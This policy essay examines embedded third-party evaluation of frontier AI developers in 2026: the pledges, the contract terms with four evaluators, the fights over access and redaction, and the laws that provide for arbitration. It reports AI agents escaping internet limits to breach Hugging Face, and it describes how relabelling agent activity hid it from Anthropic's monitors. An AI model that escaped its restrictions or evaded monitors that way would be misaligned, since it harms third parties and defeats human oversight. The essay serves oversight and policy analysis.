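In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got around limits on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, thought the usual outside testing could not have caught the problem. Evaluators often see only the finished model, shortly before release, and this problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful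 external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need the same access as employees.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already said his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), he saw them as key to checking whether developers follow their stated safety practices. Reuters reports that he also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI, and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

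Access and editorial independence are separate promises. A company could give an evaluator all the access it promised but, without editorial independence, still control how much of the evaluator's findings the public hears. Employees, for example, usually have plenty of access but no right to publish.

Evaluators published their own minimum conditions the same month, in a letter that more than 200 researchers signed. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

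At the end of September, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary, one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but the accord doesn't specify how evaluations should work, so a company could claim to comply with a fairly shallow one.

### What evaluators had already done on site

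METR had tried working inside both companies before the pledges. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, the monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing a single setting relabelled an agent's activity and hid it from the monitoring. METR said that some of the flaws would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure, which is a good argument for letting evaluators work inside companies.

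METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, tried something similar at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. Each sent one researcher. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

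The two nonprofits also investigated the Hugging Face attack. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They couldn't query the model involved. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

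METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI, and said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. But they also admitted that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. This is unusually direct evidence that dependence on access can affect a report without the developer having to threaten anyone.

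### Anthropic's agreements with Faculty and METR

Anthropic announced in September that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. In October the two companies were still working out what Faculty's staff could see and how they would report it, and had not announced a procedure for disagreements.

In October Anthropic also gave METR employee-level access for a team of six. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank examiners. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thought the comparison counted against Anthropic because large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. He also expected the six to spend most of their time just keeping up with what employees read.

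More importantly, the comparison fails because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can punish the bank, whereas METR can only report what it finds. The comments about the METR deal are mostly about access and staffing, and don't explain who decides on redactions or how METR and Anthropic would settle a disagreement.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models. Goodfire is a company that researches interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.

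| | Apollo | Transluce | METR | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models subvert their developers' controls | OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
| Who sets the scope | Both, by agreement | Both, by agreement | Both, but METR sets priorities within the run | Both, by agreement |
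| Who grants access | OpenAI, which may withhold material on stated grounds | OpenAI, which decides on each extra request | OpenAI, on agreed terms | OpenAI |
| Who pays | OpenAI supplies computing; any fee is unclear | OpenAI covers computing and equipment; Transluce takes no fee | Unclear | Unclear |
| Redactions | OpenAI may request them for confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request them for non-public information | OpenAI redacts confidential information | OpenAI redacts confidential information |
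| Publication | Two reports | A report on released models only | Findings, after redaction | Findings as the work progresses |
| If they disagree | Apollo may report refusals; OpenAI's general protocols apply | OpenAI's executives, then a board committee | OpenAI's general protocols apply | OpenAI's general protocols apply |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the general protocols and has a section on oversight and dispute resolution. Transluce's announcement describes the steps for its own agreement in some detail.

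The four subjects are broad, but in October METR had proposed a wider survey of how an AI company's models misbehave. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". OpenAI offered METR one run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It has only a preliminary agreement for a second assessment of its monitoring.

Goodfire's arrangement looks least like a review because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models. Mowshowitz thought this seemed a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Contract work can still make models safer, but it isn't an independent check on OpenAI.

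Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to invite them voluntarily. His main criticism was that the agreements fell well short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. For example, he pointed out that none of the four evaluators would check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was Amodei's original reason for wanting embedded evaluators. An evaluator could complete any of the four assessments without learning whether OpenAI had skipped a required review.

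### How Apollo's terms work

Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, a team of six will spend four months testing four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers' controls, that strong tests don't bring out subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI agreed to give Apollo relevant code and data, results from reinforcement learning, and intermediate versions of its models to question, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but not merely because the material makes the company look bad.

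The limit on redactions works the same way. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for one of Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. This protects Apollo's conclusions better than its evidence. Suppose Apollo finds that a change to the training rewards made models more deceptive. The details of the rewards would be the evidence for this finding, and they are probably also a trade secret. OpenAI could legitimately ask Apollo to remove them, and nobody outside could tell whether confidentiality was the real reason. Apollo could still publish the conclusion and explain how the redaction weakened the evidence for it.

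The rules on conversations with employees are stricter. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest others. If an employee OpenAI hasn't chosen approaches the evaluators, the evaluators have to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, NPR story, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

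If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for two weeks of training, Apollo can't publish the remark, so it asks OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI agrees, Apollo can report the gap. If not, Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish whatever it can establish there. If its agreed access doesn't cover those records, it can only report that OpenAI declined an attestation and how this limits its conclusions.

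Readers learn less from such a refusal if OpenAI often refuses for innocent reasons. Suppose Apollo asks about 100 remarks, 20 of them true and damaging, and OpenAI refuses all 20. If it also refuses half of the other 80, perhaps because its lawyers dislike signing things, only a third of its refusals are about true and damaging remarks. If it refuses just 8 of the 80, the share rises to 71%. Apollo could therefore make each refusal more informative by publishing how many attestations it requested and how many it got.

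There is a decent reason for requiring attestation, since employees gossip, misremember and exaggerate, and a report that repeated an engineer's mistake would be unfair to OpenAI and embarrassing for Apollo. But independent proof would solve that problem without giving OpenAI a say. Apollo mainly benefits from the attestation rule when it can't get such proof, and in those cases OpenAI decides what the public hears.

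Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for an evaluator's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This right helps readers, but it may also make evaluators more willing to sign weak agreements. Suppose an evaluator values narrow access at 4 and no access at 0. If signing a weak agreement to get narrow access would damage its reputation by 5, it should refuse. If publishing the limits would reduce that damage to 1, it should accept. A developer that wants to offer narrow access therefore has its own reason to grant this right.

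### Taking a disagreement to the board

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most complete public account of what happens when the parties disagree. A dispute over access, redactions or other conditions goes first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI. Transluce can then take it to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also go to the committee directly.

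The committee isn't a neutral third party, because it belongs to the organisation that Transluce is assessing. But its members are less exposed to the pressure to release a model than the managers whose tests Transluce will examine. They will also receive the complete findings, so OpenAI's managers can't use redactions to hide bad news from them. This resembles the power of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust to request a review.

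Transluce doesn't say whether the committee's answer is final, whether it must give reasons or how quickly it must respond. The response time matters because the pilot lasts six weeks from early December, so a dispute over access that took three weeks to settle would use up half of it.

Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. The public wouldn't hear about a serious problem in such a model, though the committee would. This is a large gap, given that internal models carried out the Hugging Face attack. Transluce will, however, publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined.

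The two organisations intend to do a longer assessment in early 2027, with broader access and information on how test results affect release decisions. A developer can use the prospect of a better second agreement to keep an evaluator patient during a disappointing first one, though most sensible organisations would also start small when testing a new arrangement.

Charnock and colleagues would give the evaluator a stronger position. They recommend that a developer grant every request for access unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and share that reason with the evaluator. They also want:

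- continuous assessments instead of short visits, with public reports at least every quarter
- a narrow right for the developer to redact sensitive information, while the evaluator keeps editorial control
- a named senior employee who has to respond to the findings
- escalation of serious or unresolved concerns to the board or a similar body, and eventually to a government if the company fails to deal with them.

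The listed options for escalation range from the company's own board to a government, but none is a neutral arbitrator who could decide, for example, whether a paragraph contains a trade secret. Some newer proposals would use arbitration to resolve disputes over access.

### The bargaining over publication

Less than a month after Amodei used the phrase "without editorial control", Reuters reported on negotiations that seemed to contradict it. Two people familiar with the talks said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that both companies wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October. By 8 October the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have moved on, according to one of them.

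Both companies disputed at least part of this. Anthropic told Reuters that the description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the evaluators learned how its models work and built a relationship with the company. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

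In its answer, Anthropic partly concedes the point, because a right to approve a report is editorial control. If Anthropic counts Faculty as a new evaluator, Faculty would be the first organisation to benefit from Amodei's pledge, even though the pledge's main promise doesn't yet cover it.

OpenAI's answer doesn't fit its most recent practice at the time, the summer pilot on monitoring, in which METR and Redwood had no independent right to disclose redactions. OpenAI may have treated that pilot as an exception or changed its position after August. METR and Redwood expected more transparency in later evaluations, and the November agreements with Apollo and Transluce let both evaluators tell readers when redactions affect their conclusions.

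The evaluators' letter, both companies, and Charnock and colleagues all allow for some control over sensitive information, or at least don't rule it out. They disagree about who decides whether a sentence is sensitive. A contract that Reuters saw barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Under a clause like that, the company wins every disagreement about what counts as confidential unless the evaluator is willing to go to court.

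### The case for secrecy

The companies have serious reasons to be careful with embedded evaluators, who might see how a company's best model was trained and join a competitor a month later. Even an honest evaluator would remember the useful ideas they had seen. Anthropic and OpenAI both hope for valuations in the trillions of dollars, and much of that value depends on techniques that a knowledgeable visitor could describe in a few sentences.

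Evaluators on site are also likely to come across secrets by accident. Charnock and colleagues consider this risk greater than in remote testing, where the developer chooses exactly what to send. A report explaining how an AI agent could escape its restrictions is also a security risk, since it might help a hacker or someone else's agent. And a company may worry that a court will order an evaluator to hand over its notes. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over loss of control of its AI agents, which gave the company particular reason to think about such orders.

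Companies can reduce these risks without affecting the evaluator's conclusions by checking evaluators' backgrounds, requiring them to keep their notes on company devices and making them wait before working for a competitor. Working on site helps with the first two, and may be safer than sending the same material to an evaluator's own office.

Other precautions have greater drawbacks. Reuters' sources said the companies were discussing having employees watch evaluators work. That would make theft harder, but an engineer might be less candid with a colleague listening. The companies also discussed barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. METR has since made agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any such rule must apply to individuals rather than organisations. Even so, a small nonprofit would need a separate team for each company.

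Secrecy is a good explanation for restrictions on documents, devices and publication, but a weaker one for letting OpenAI choose which employees an evaluator meets, because the evaluators have already agreed to keep secrets and the excluded employees don't necessarily know more of them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She also pointed out that none of the four organisations could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI's reluctance is understandable, since Slack would reveal a huge amount unrelated to safety, but access that excludes Slack is hard to call "employee-like".

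OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that evaluators could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the approved list.

### The three dismissals

By the time OpenAI announced the agreements, it had fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside investigators. According to Mowshowitz's summary, OpenAI said it fired the three for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety.

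The three researchers say OpenAI is retreating from Altman's promise and that the November terms make it easy for the company to hide things. Korbak wrote that evaluators need real employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". Mikita Balesni, another of the three, recalled that during his last week at OpenAI he saw outside evaluators negotiating for small improvements in access. He said nobody had a good answer when he asked colleagues why the company was negotiating at all after Altman's public commitment.

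These accounts could both be true, since the researchers could have broken a legitimate confidentiality rule and still be right about the promise. Outsiders don't know enough about what the researchers shared, with whom, and what they had permission to share to judge whether the dismissals were fair. The employer decided its own dispute with the researchers over evaluation access.

Whoever was right, an OpenAI employee who knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over sharing information with outsiders will probably be more careful about what to tell Apollo. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about a chilling effect. OpenAI could reduce this effect by promising in writing not to punish anyone for honestly answering an embedded evaluator's questions. The promise would have to cover mistakes about what was confidential, because a nervous employee would worry about making them.

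### What an evaluator can threaten

An evaluator that dislikes the terms can refuse to sign, but Apollo's experience suggests that this threat alone gives it little leverage. At the end of September, Apollo argued that meaningful testing required the same access an employee has, and in November it accepted much less. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo said beforehand that the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Transluce also told readers that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Both seem to have decided that narrow access was better than none, which may well be right, but a developer that expects evaluators to reason this way has no need to offer more.

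Refusal would be more powerful if the evaluators acted together, because there are few respected organisations in this field and OpenAI could not easily have replaced all four. But each has its own contract. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, criticised the company for giving the evaluators very different amounts of time and access. Different assessments need different terms, so the variation isn't suspicious in itself, but it makes it harder for the evaluators to insist on a common minimum, like the one in their September letter.

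An evaluator can also complain in public once the work has begun, as Apollo did less than three weeks after the announcement. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training", according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). Mark Chen of OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation of the "initial access" the company had intended to give, and said it was disappointed at an attempt to influence its decisions while talks continued.

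OpenAI's announcement partly supports both sides. OpenAI promised Apollo "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", which sounds like more than part of one model's training. But "selected" leaves the choice to OpenAI, and the list covered only the first stage of the assessment. Apollo could reasonably have expected more, although it was also reasonable for OpenAI to say that more was coming. Nightingale thought the access offered was less than OpenAI had announced and too little to assess Apollo's four claims.

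A specialist could probably settle most of this in a few days. They would need to decide whether one part of one model's training is enough evidence to judge four claims about OpenAI's models. That question is fairly narrow and technical, and the answer wouldn't decide whether to release anything, so expert determination should work. Instead, the two organisations argued through social media and the press, and they were still negotiating on 5 December. Neither news report mentions an appeal to OpenAI's board.

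Chen's annoyance suggests that publicity has some effect. Faisal reports that OpenAI has argued that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate the most advanced models, and that the industry can rely on outside organisations such as Apollo. If Apollo quit and said it had too little access to judge anything, legislators would have a good reason to doubt that argument. This gives an evaluator more power than its size suggests. The theory section's k, the cost to a developer of overriding an outsider, rises when the developer needs that outsider to support its argument.

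But an evaluator can't make this threat very often. Apollo also wants to finish the current assessment and be invited to do the next one. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Apollo's public complaint is evidence that evaluators will sometimes risk losing that access, but METR and Redwood's decisions about their Hugging Face report are evidence that they aren't always willing to.

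### New evaluators and familiar ones

Anthropic's policy of trusting familiar evaluators more than new ones is the clearest example of prior cooperation changing the terms of an AI evaluation. A company that has worked with METR for a year knows whether METR keeps secrets, how it handles an ambiguous redaction and whether it corrects its mistakes. The company can risk giving up the right to approve METR's reports because it has a fair idea of what METR will do without that approval. It knows much less about a new evaluator, which may also misunderstand how the company's models work.

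A less comfortable explanation is that a familiar evaluator has learned what the company will accept. If an evaluator already softens its drafts to keep its access, the developer gains little from a formal right to approve them. METR criticised Anthropic's evidence in its reviews of the company's risk reports and then got more access, which is some evidence against this explanation. The two explanations could both be partly true.

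The policy also means that an organisation that has never depended on Anthropic's goodwill, and so may be the best placed to criticise it, would start with the least control over its own report. Anthropic could address this by ending its right of approval on a set date or after a set number of completed assessments, rather than deciding for itself when an evaluator stops being new.

Prior cooperation seems to have helped much less at OpenAI. Apollo had already worked with OpenAI on several studies, including tests of training designed to prevent scheming, but it still faced approved staff lists and an argument over scope. METR and Redwood had just spent the summer there, but OpenAI gave METR a narrower alignment assessment than METR had proposed. The new work reaches further into how OpenAI trains its models, so a good record on earlier projects may not have seemed sufficient. The companies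 may also have different attitudes to outsiders, but two companies are too few to tell which explanation is right.

### Did the pledges change the terms?

A vague promise can be useful even if nobody can enforce it, because people can cite it when they make demands. Before the September pledges, an evaluator that wanted employee-like access had to ask for it as a favour. Afterwards it could quote Altman, and Balesni, NPR's interviewees and Nightingale all judged OpenAI's offer against his words.

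The strongest sign that actual terms changed is in the rules on publication. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, evaluators couldn't independently disclose redactions, but by November Apollo and Transluce could explain how restrictions had affected their conclusions. Anthropic's position also seems to have softened in early October. The pledges may only partly explain these changes, because the companies were under pressure from several directions after the Hugging Face attack, and METR and Redwood had expected better terms anyway.

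The pledges secured less access at OpenAI than at Anthropic. Transluce said its access wasn't employee-like, though it had every reason to present its new agreement favourably. OpenAI linked the November agreements to the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz noticed that the company didn't mention Altman's promise. The accord is much easier to satisfy than that promise because it calls only for independent assessment and sets no level of access. OpenAI could still reach the higher standard in 2027 if the follow-up assessments are as broad as it has suggested. Korbak thinks Altman's promise was an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to abandon quietly, and the narrow scope Apollo described in December makes his reading look more plausible than it did in November.

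## Laws and proposals on who has the last word

Apollo and OpenAI had nobody to rule on whether one part of one model's training was enough evidence to test four claims. Several laws and proposals from the past two years would give a third party some say in a dispute like that, though usually less than their titles suggest. They show what their drafters intended, what powers officials hold, who would decide if a developer and an evaluator disagreed, and whether anyone would have to comply. Most haven't taken effect, and some never will, so they can't show whether developers would obey them or whether they would make anyone safer.

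### Binding rulings on access, opinions on findings

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed proposal, in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. They design a system around independent verification organisations (IVOs), licensed bodies that would check AI systems against stated criteria for safety, risk and trustworthiness. These researchers work for organisations in the evaluation field and so have an interest in its growth, but their proposal is unusually specific about disputes.

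Before testing a system, an IVO would write down the question it wants to answer, the version it will test, its methods and the information it needs. A separate oversight body would check that the request was proportionate. A company that objected would have to propose an alternative. If the company and the IVO still couldn't agree, an "arbitration authority" would decide whether the company had to hand over the information or could use its alternative. That decision would be final and legally binding.

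Disputes over findings would follow a different process. The company could respond to the IVO's final report by fixing the problem or explaining why the report was wrong, and the IVO would retest any fixes. If they still disagreed on a technical point, a "skilled IVO panel" of one or more IVOs not involved in the original work would give an opinion. Any disagreement the panel failed to resolve would stay visible in the assessment record. Kalkar and colleagues adapted the panel idea from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which can require an independent expert to review a financial firm at the firm's expense.

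The principle behind this division is that an IVO's findings are "evidence, not verdicts". Regulators, courts, insurers and customers would decide what to do about them. Thibaut and Walker recommended a similar separation for disputes that mix questions of fact with conflicts of interest.

Kalkar and colleagues accept that a company may still withhold information, even under binding arbitration. In that case, they say, the IVO should report what it couldn't assess and, if necessary, return a finding of insufficient evidence, so that the company can't pass by withholding evidence. But their plan doesn't specify a penalty for defying the arbitrator, and without one, a legally binding order may have little more effect than a public request.

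### Arbitration as part of an audit

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) would give more power to the evaluator and say less about the arbitrator. Their contributors include people from METR, Apollo and Transluce, although not every contributor endorses every claim.

Brundage and colleagues propose that if a company refused access without adequate justification, the auditor would draw an "adverse inference", which means counting the refusal against the company. They compare this with financial auditing, where an auditor that can't get enough evidence about a company's accounts qualifies its opinion or declines to give one. They also want a fair process for arbitrating disagreements between auditors and companies.

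Before the auditor finished its report, the company could correct factual errors, supply missing context and respond to preliminary conclusions. The auditor would document these responses and, where appropriate, include them in the final record. Any remaining disagreements would go to a further stage, "such as arbitration", that wouldn't significantly delay the audit. Disputes over redactions would also go to arbitration, or to a standards body once one existed.

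Brundage and colleagues don't say whether the arbitrator could change an auditor's conclusion. They want the procedure to be fair to the company and to preserve the auditor's independence, but those aims conflict if an arbitrator can order an auditor to say that a model is safe.

### One dispute under both proposals

An evaluator might ask for six weeks of training logs to check whether a developer's monitoring would catch an AI agent trying to disable its own restrictions. The developer might refuse because the logs reveal how it designs its training rewards, and offer a written summary instead.

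Under Kalkar and colleagues' system, the evaluator has already listed the logs in its plan and the oversight body has approved the request. The arbitrator could find the summary inadequate because the evaluator would be relying on the developer's account of what it was supposed to check. The arbitrator could then order the developer to let two evaluators read the logs on the developer's premises, without copying them.

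The evaluator then stages 100 attempts to disable the restrictions, and the monitor misses 12. The developer says the real number is 3, because another safeguard stopped 9 of the attempts the monitor missed. A skilled panel might reply that the monitor fails 12% of the time and the whole system 3%, and that the report should give both figures. The developer could still advertise the 3%, and a regulator could decide that the 12% mattered more.

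Under Brundage and colleagues' system, the evaluator can decide without waiting for a ruling that the developer's reason for withholding the logs is inadequate. It can then say that it couldn't confirm that the monitoring works, or treat the refusal as a bad sign. The developer could challenge that inference in arbitration, and might win if it had offered the evaluator a secure way to read the logs.

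Later, the developer sees the draft report and points out that it omits the nine attempts the other safeguard stopped. The evaluator adds them or records the objection. If the evaluator refused to add them, an arbitrator could reasonably rule that the omission was a factual error. The arbitrator would find it much harder to rule on a demand that the report call the monitoring "adequate", because adequacy depends on how much risk people are willing to accept.

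An adverse inference is quick and requires no new institution, but it leaves the evaluator to judge the developer's excuse. An arbitrator can examine the excuse and suggest a solution that neither side proposed, but takes longer. A contract could use both by letting the evaluator draw the inference immediately and requiring it to withdraw the inference if the arbitrator later sided with the developer.

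### Why access suits a binding ruling better

If a developer is ordered to open its logs for five days, a neutral third party can check that it complied. But a ruling that a monitor fails 12% of the time can't make either side believe that figure. It could at most control what each side says in public, and a power to silence mistaken evaluators could also be used to silence correct ones.

Access also has to come before any finding. A developer can prevent a finding by never sharing its logs, but if it loses an argument about a finding, the report still stands. Developers therefore gain more from stalling over access than from arguing about findings, and a procedure that ends the stalling is more useful in disputes over access.

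The users of a finding also need different levels of confidence. An insurer might raise its price because of a 10% chance that the evaluator is right, while a court in a civil case normally asks whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. A single binding answer would discard information that both could use. It might also soon stop applying, since Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to the version and use of the system that the IVO tested.

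An evaluator can correct a number after a mistaken opinion on a finding, but a mistaken ruling on access can do more lasting damage because a developer can't take back a secret once a visitor has seen it. This is why Kalkar and colleagues want IVOs and their staff to pass security checks before they see anything, and want an IVO that mishandles secrets to lose its designation.

Advisory findings also only postpone the binding decision. If a law restricts models above some level of capability, somebody has to rule on whether a model is above it. In Kalkar and colleagues' plan, a regulator or a court would make that ruling, and might have to choose between the IVO and the panel while knowing less about the subject than either.

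### What the laws require

None of the enacted American laws described here gives an evaluator the last word on a release. The European Union's AI Act doesn't either, but it lets officials take a model off the market.

| Law or bill | Who checks the developer | Who can settle a disagreement | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor that it hires every year | A court, if the attorney general sues | Publish the audit, with redactions |
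| California SB 813 | An IVO, if it chooses to hire one | A court, if somebody sues over harm | Nothing before a lawsuit |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission or experts it appoints | The Commission, subject to review in court | Comply or risk a fine |
| FRONTIER AI Act | A licensed IVO, every six months | Nobody yet, because it is only a bill | Nothing yet |

### Illinois: an annual audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the first to require independent audits.

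An Illinois law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. Each must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but the developer chooses the auditor.

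The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. But the Act has no procedure for deciding what is reasonably necessary. An auditor that couldn't get the logs in the earlier example could say so in its report, which must describe the information it reviewed. If the attorney general sued the developer for failing to have a proper audit, a court might decide whether the logs were reasonably necessary, probably long after the audit.

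The auditor has more control over the findings. Its lead auditor signs the report, which must describe any material departures from the requirements and may recommend improvements. The Act does not require the developer to adopt these recommendations. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It makes the redactions itself but must describe and justify them. The copy it sends to the state is also redacted.

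The developer can still be penalized for what the auditor found. A developer that doesn't comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can seek these penalties, and a court has to impose them. The larger penalty is little more than an hour's revenue at the $2 billion a month that OpenAI said it was making in March 2026. A public lawsuit by the state would probably cost a developer more in lost customers than in fines.

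The auditor must also accept most of the developer's own rules. The developer writes the framework, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. An Illinois auditor who agreed could report that Anthropic had failed to follow its framework, but couldn't impose a stricter one.

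Developers also do not have to wait for the audit before releasing a model. According to Kalkar and colleagues, leading AI developers release a new model about every two months on average, so roughly six could come out between annual audits.

### California and Connecticut: voluntary verification

California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Its final text gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending or removing them (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

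Developers don't have to hire an IVO. The agency can suspend an IVO for misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records or weak cybersecurity, but this doesn't give the state control over what a developer does with the IVO's advice. A developer that didn't like an IVO's conclusions could hire a different IVO next time.

The law's main effect on disputes may come in court. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor performed an audit to one of the law's standards will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Because this wording covers only whether an audit took place, a developer could cite one in its defence even if it had ignored the recommendations, although the other side's lawyers would surely ask about them.

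This gives a cautious developer mixed incentives. A favourable audit could help it in court, but an unfavourable one would prove that it had known about the problem, so some companies may prefer not to request an audit. A companion law, AB 1405, will require AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. That should make auditors easier to identify and compare, but it won't make anyone follow their advice.

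Connecticut's HB 5222, which the legislature passed in May 2026, tests the idea on a smaller scale. Kalkar and colleagues describe a pilot in which the state can approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against state standards. Participation is voluntary, but companies that pass can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases. This resembles the credibility bonus in the theory section's worked example, because a favourable verdict is worth more to a company if a court will give it weight. A company that fails does not get the bonus but can carry on as before.

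### The European Union: the Commission decides

The EU's AI Act set up a scientific panel of independent experts, who can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission may investigate in response but doesn't have to.

If it does, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request technical access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine. In the dispute over training logs, the Commission would therefore act as the evaluator and do much of the arbitrator's job. This would avoid a lot of delay, but the company would lose some of the protection of a neutral third party with no stake in the investigation.

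If an evaluation raises serious and well-supported concerns about a large-scale risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. Where necessary, it can also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with annual sales of $24 billion, 3% is $720 million, or 240 times the largest penalty for a single violation in Illinois. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

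The sequence moves from advice to a binding decision as evidence builds up, and a different body acts at each stage. Outside evaluators cannot start it, so if METR thought a model was too dangerous to sell in Europe, it would have to persuade the scientific panel or the Commission to act. The enforcement powers date only from August 2026, so it is too early to judge how willing the Commission is to use them against a major developer.

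### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to undergo an assessment every six months, in which IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce would check whether the developers were reducing catastrophic risks. In October, Kalkar and colleagues still listed the bill as introduced, so it was not yet law.

A separate discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation license the IVOs. It would override some state AI laws and protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Illinois's Act already lets a developer comply by following a federal law that the state has designated, as long as that law requires audits that are substantially equivalent or stricter.

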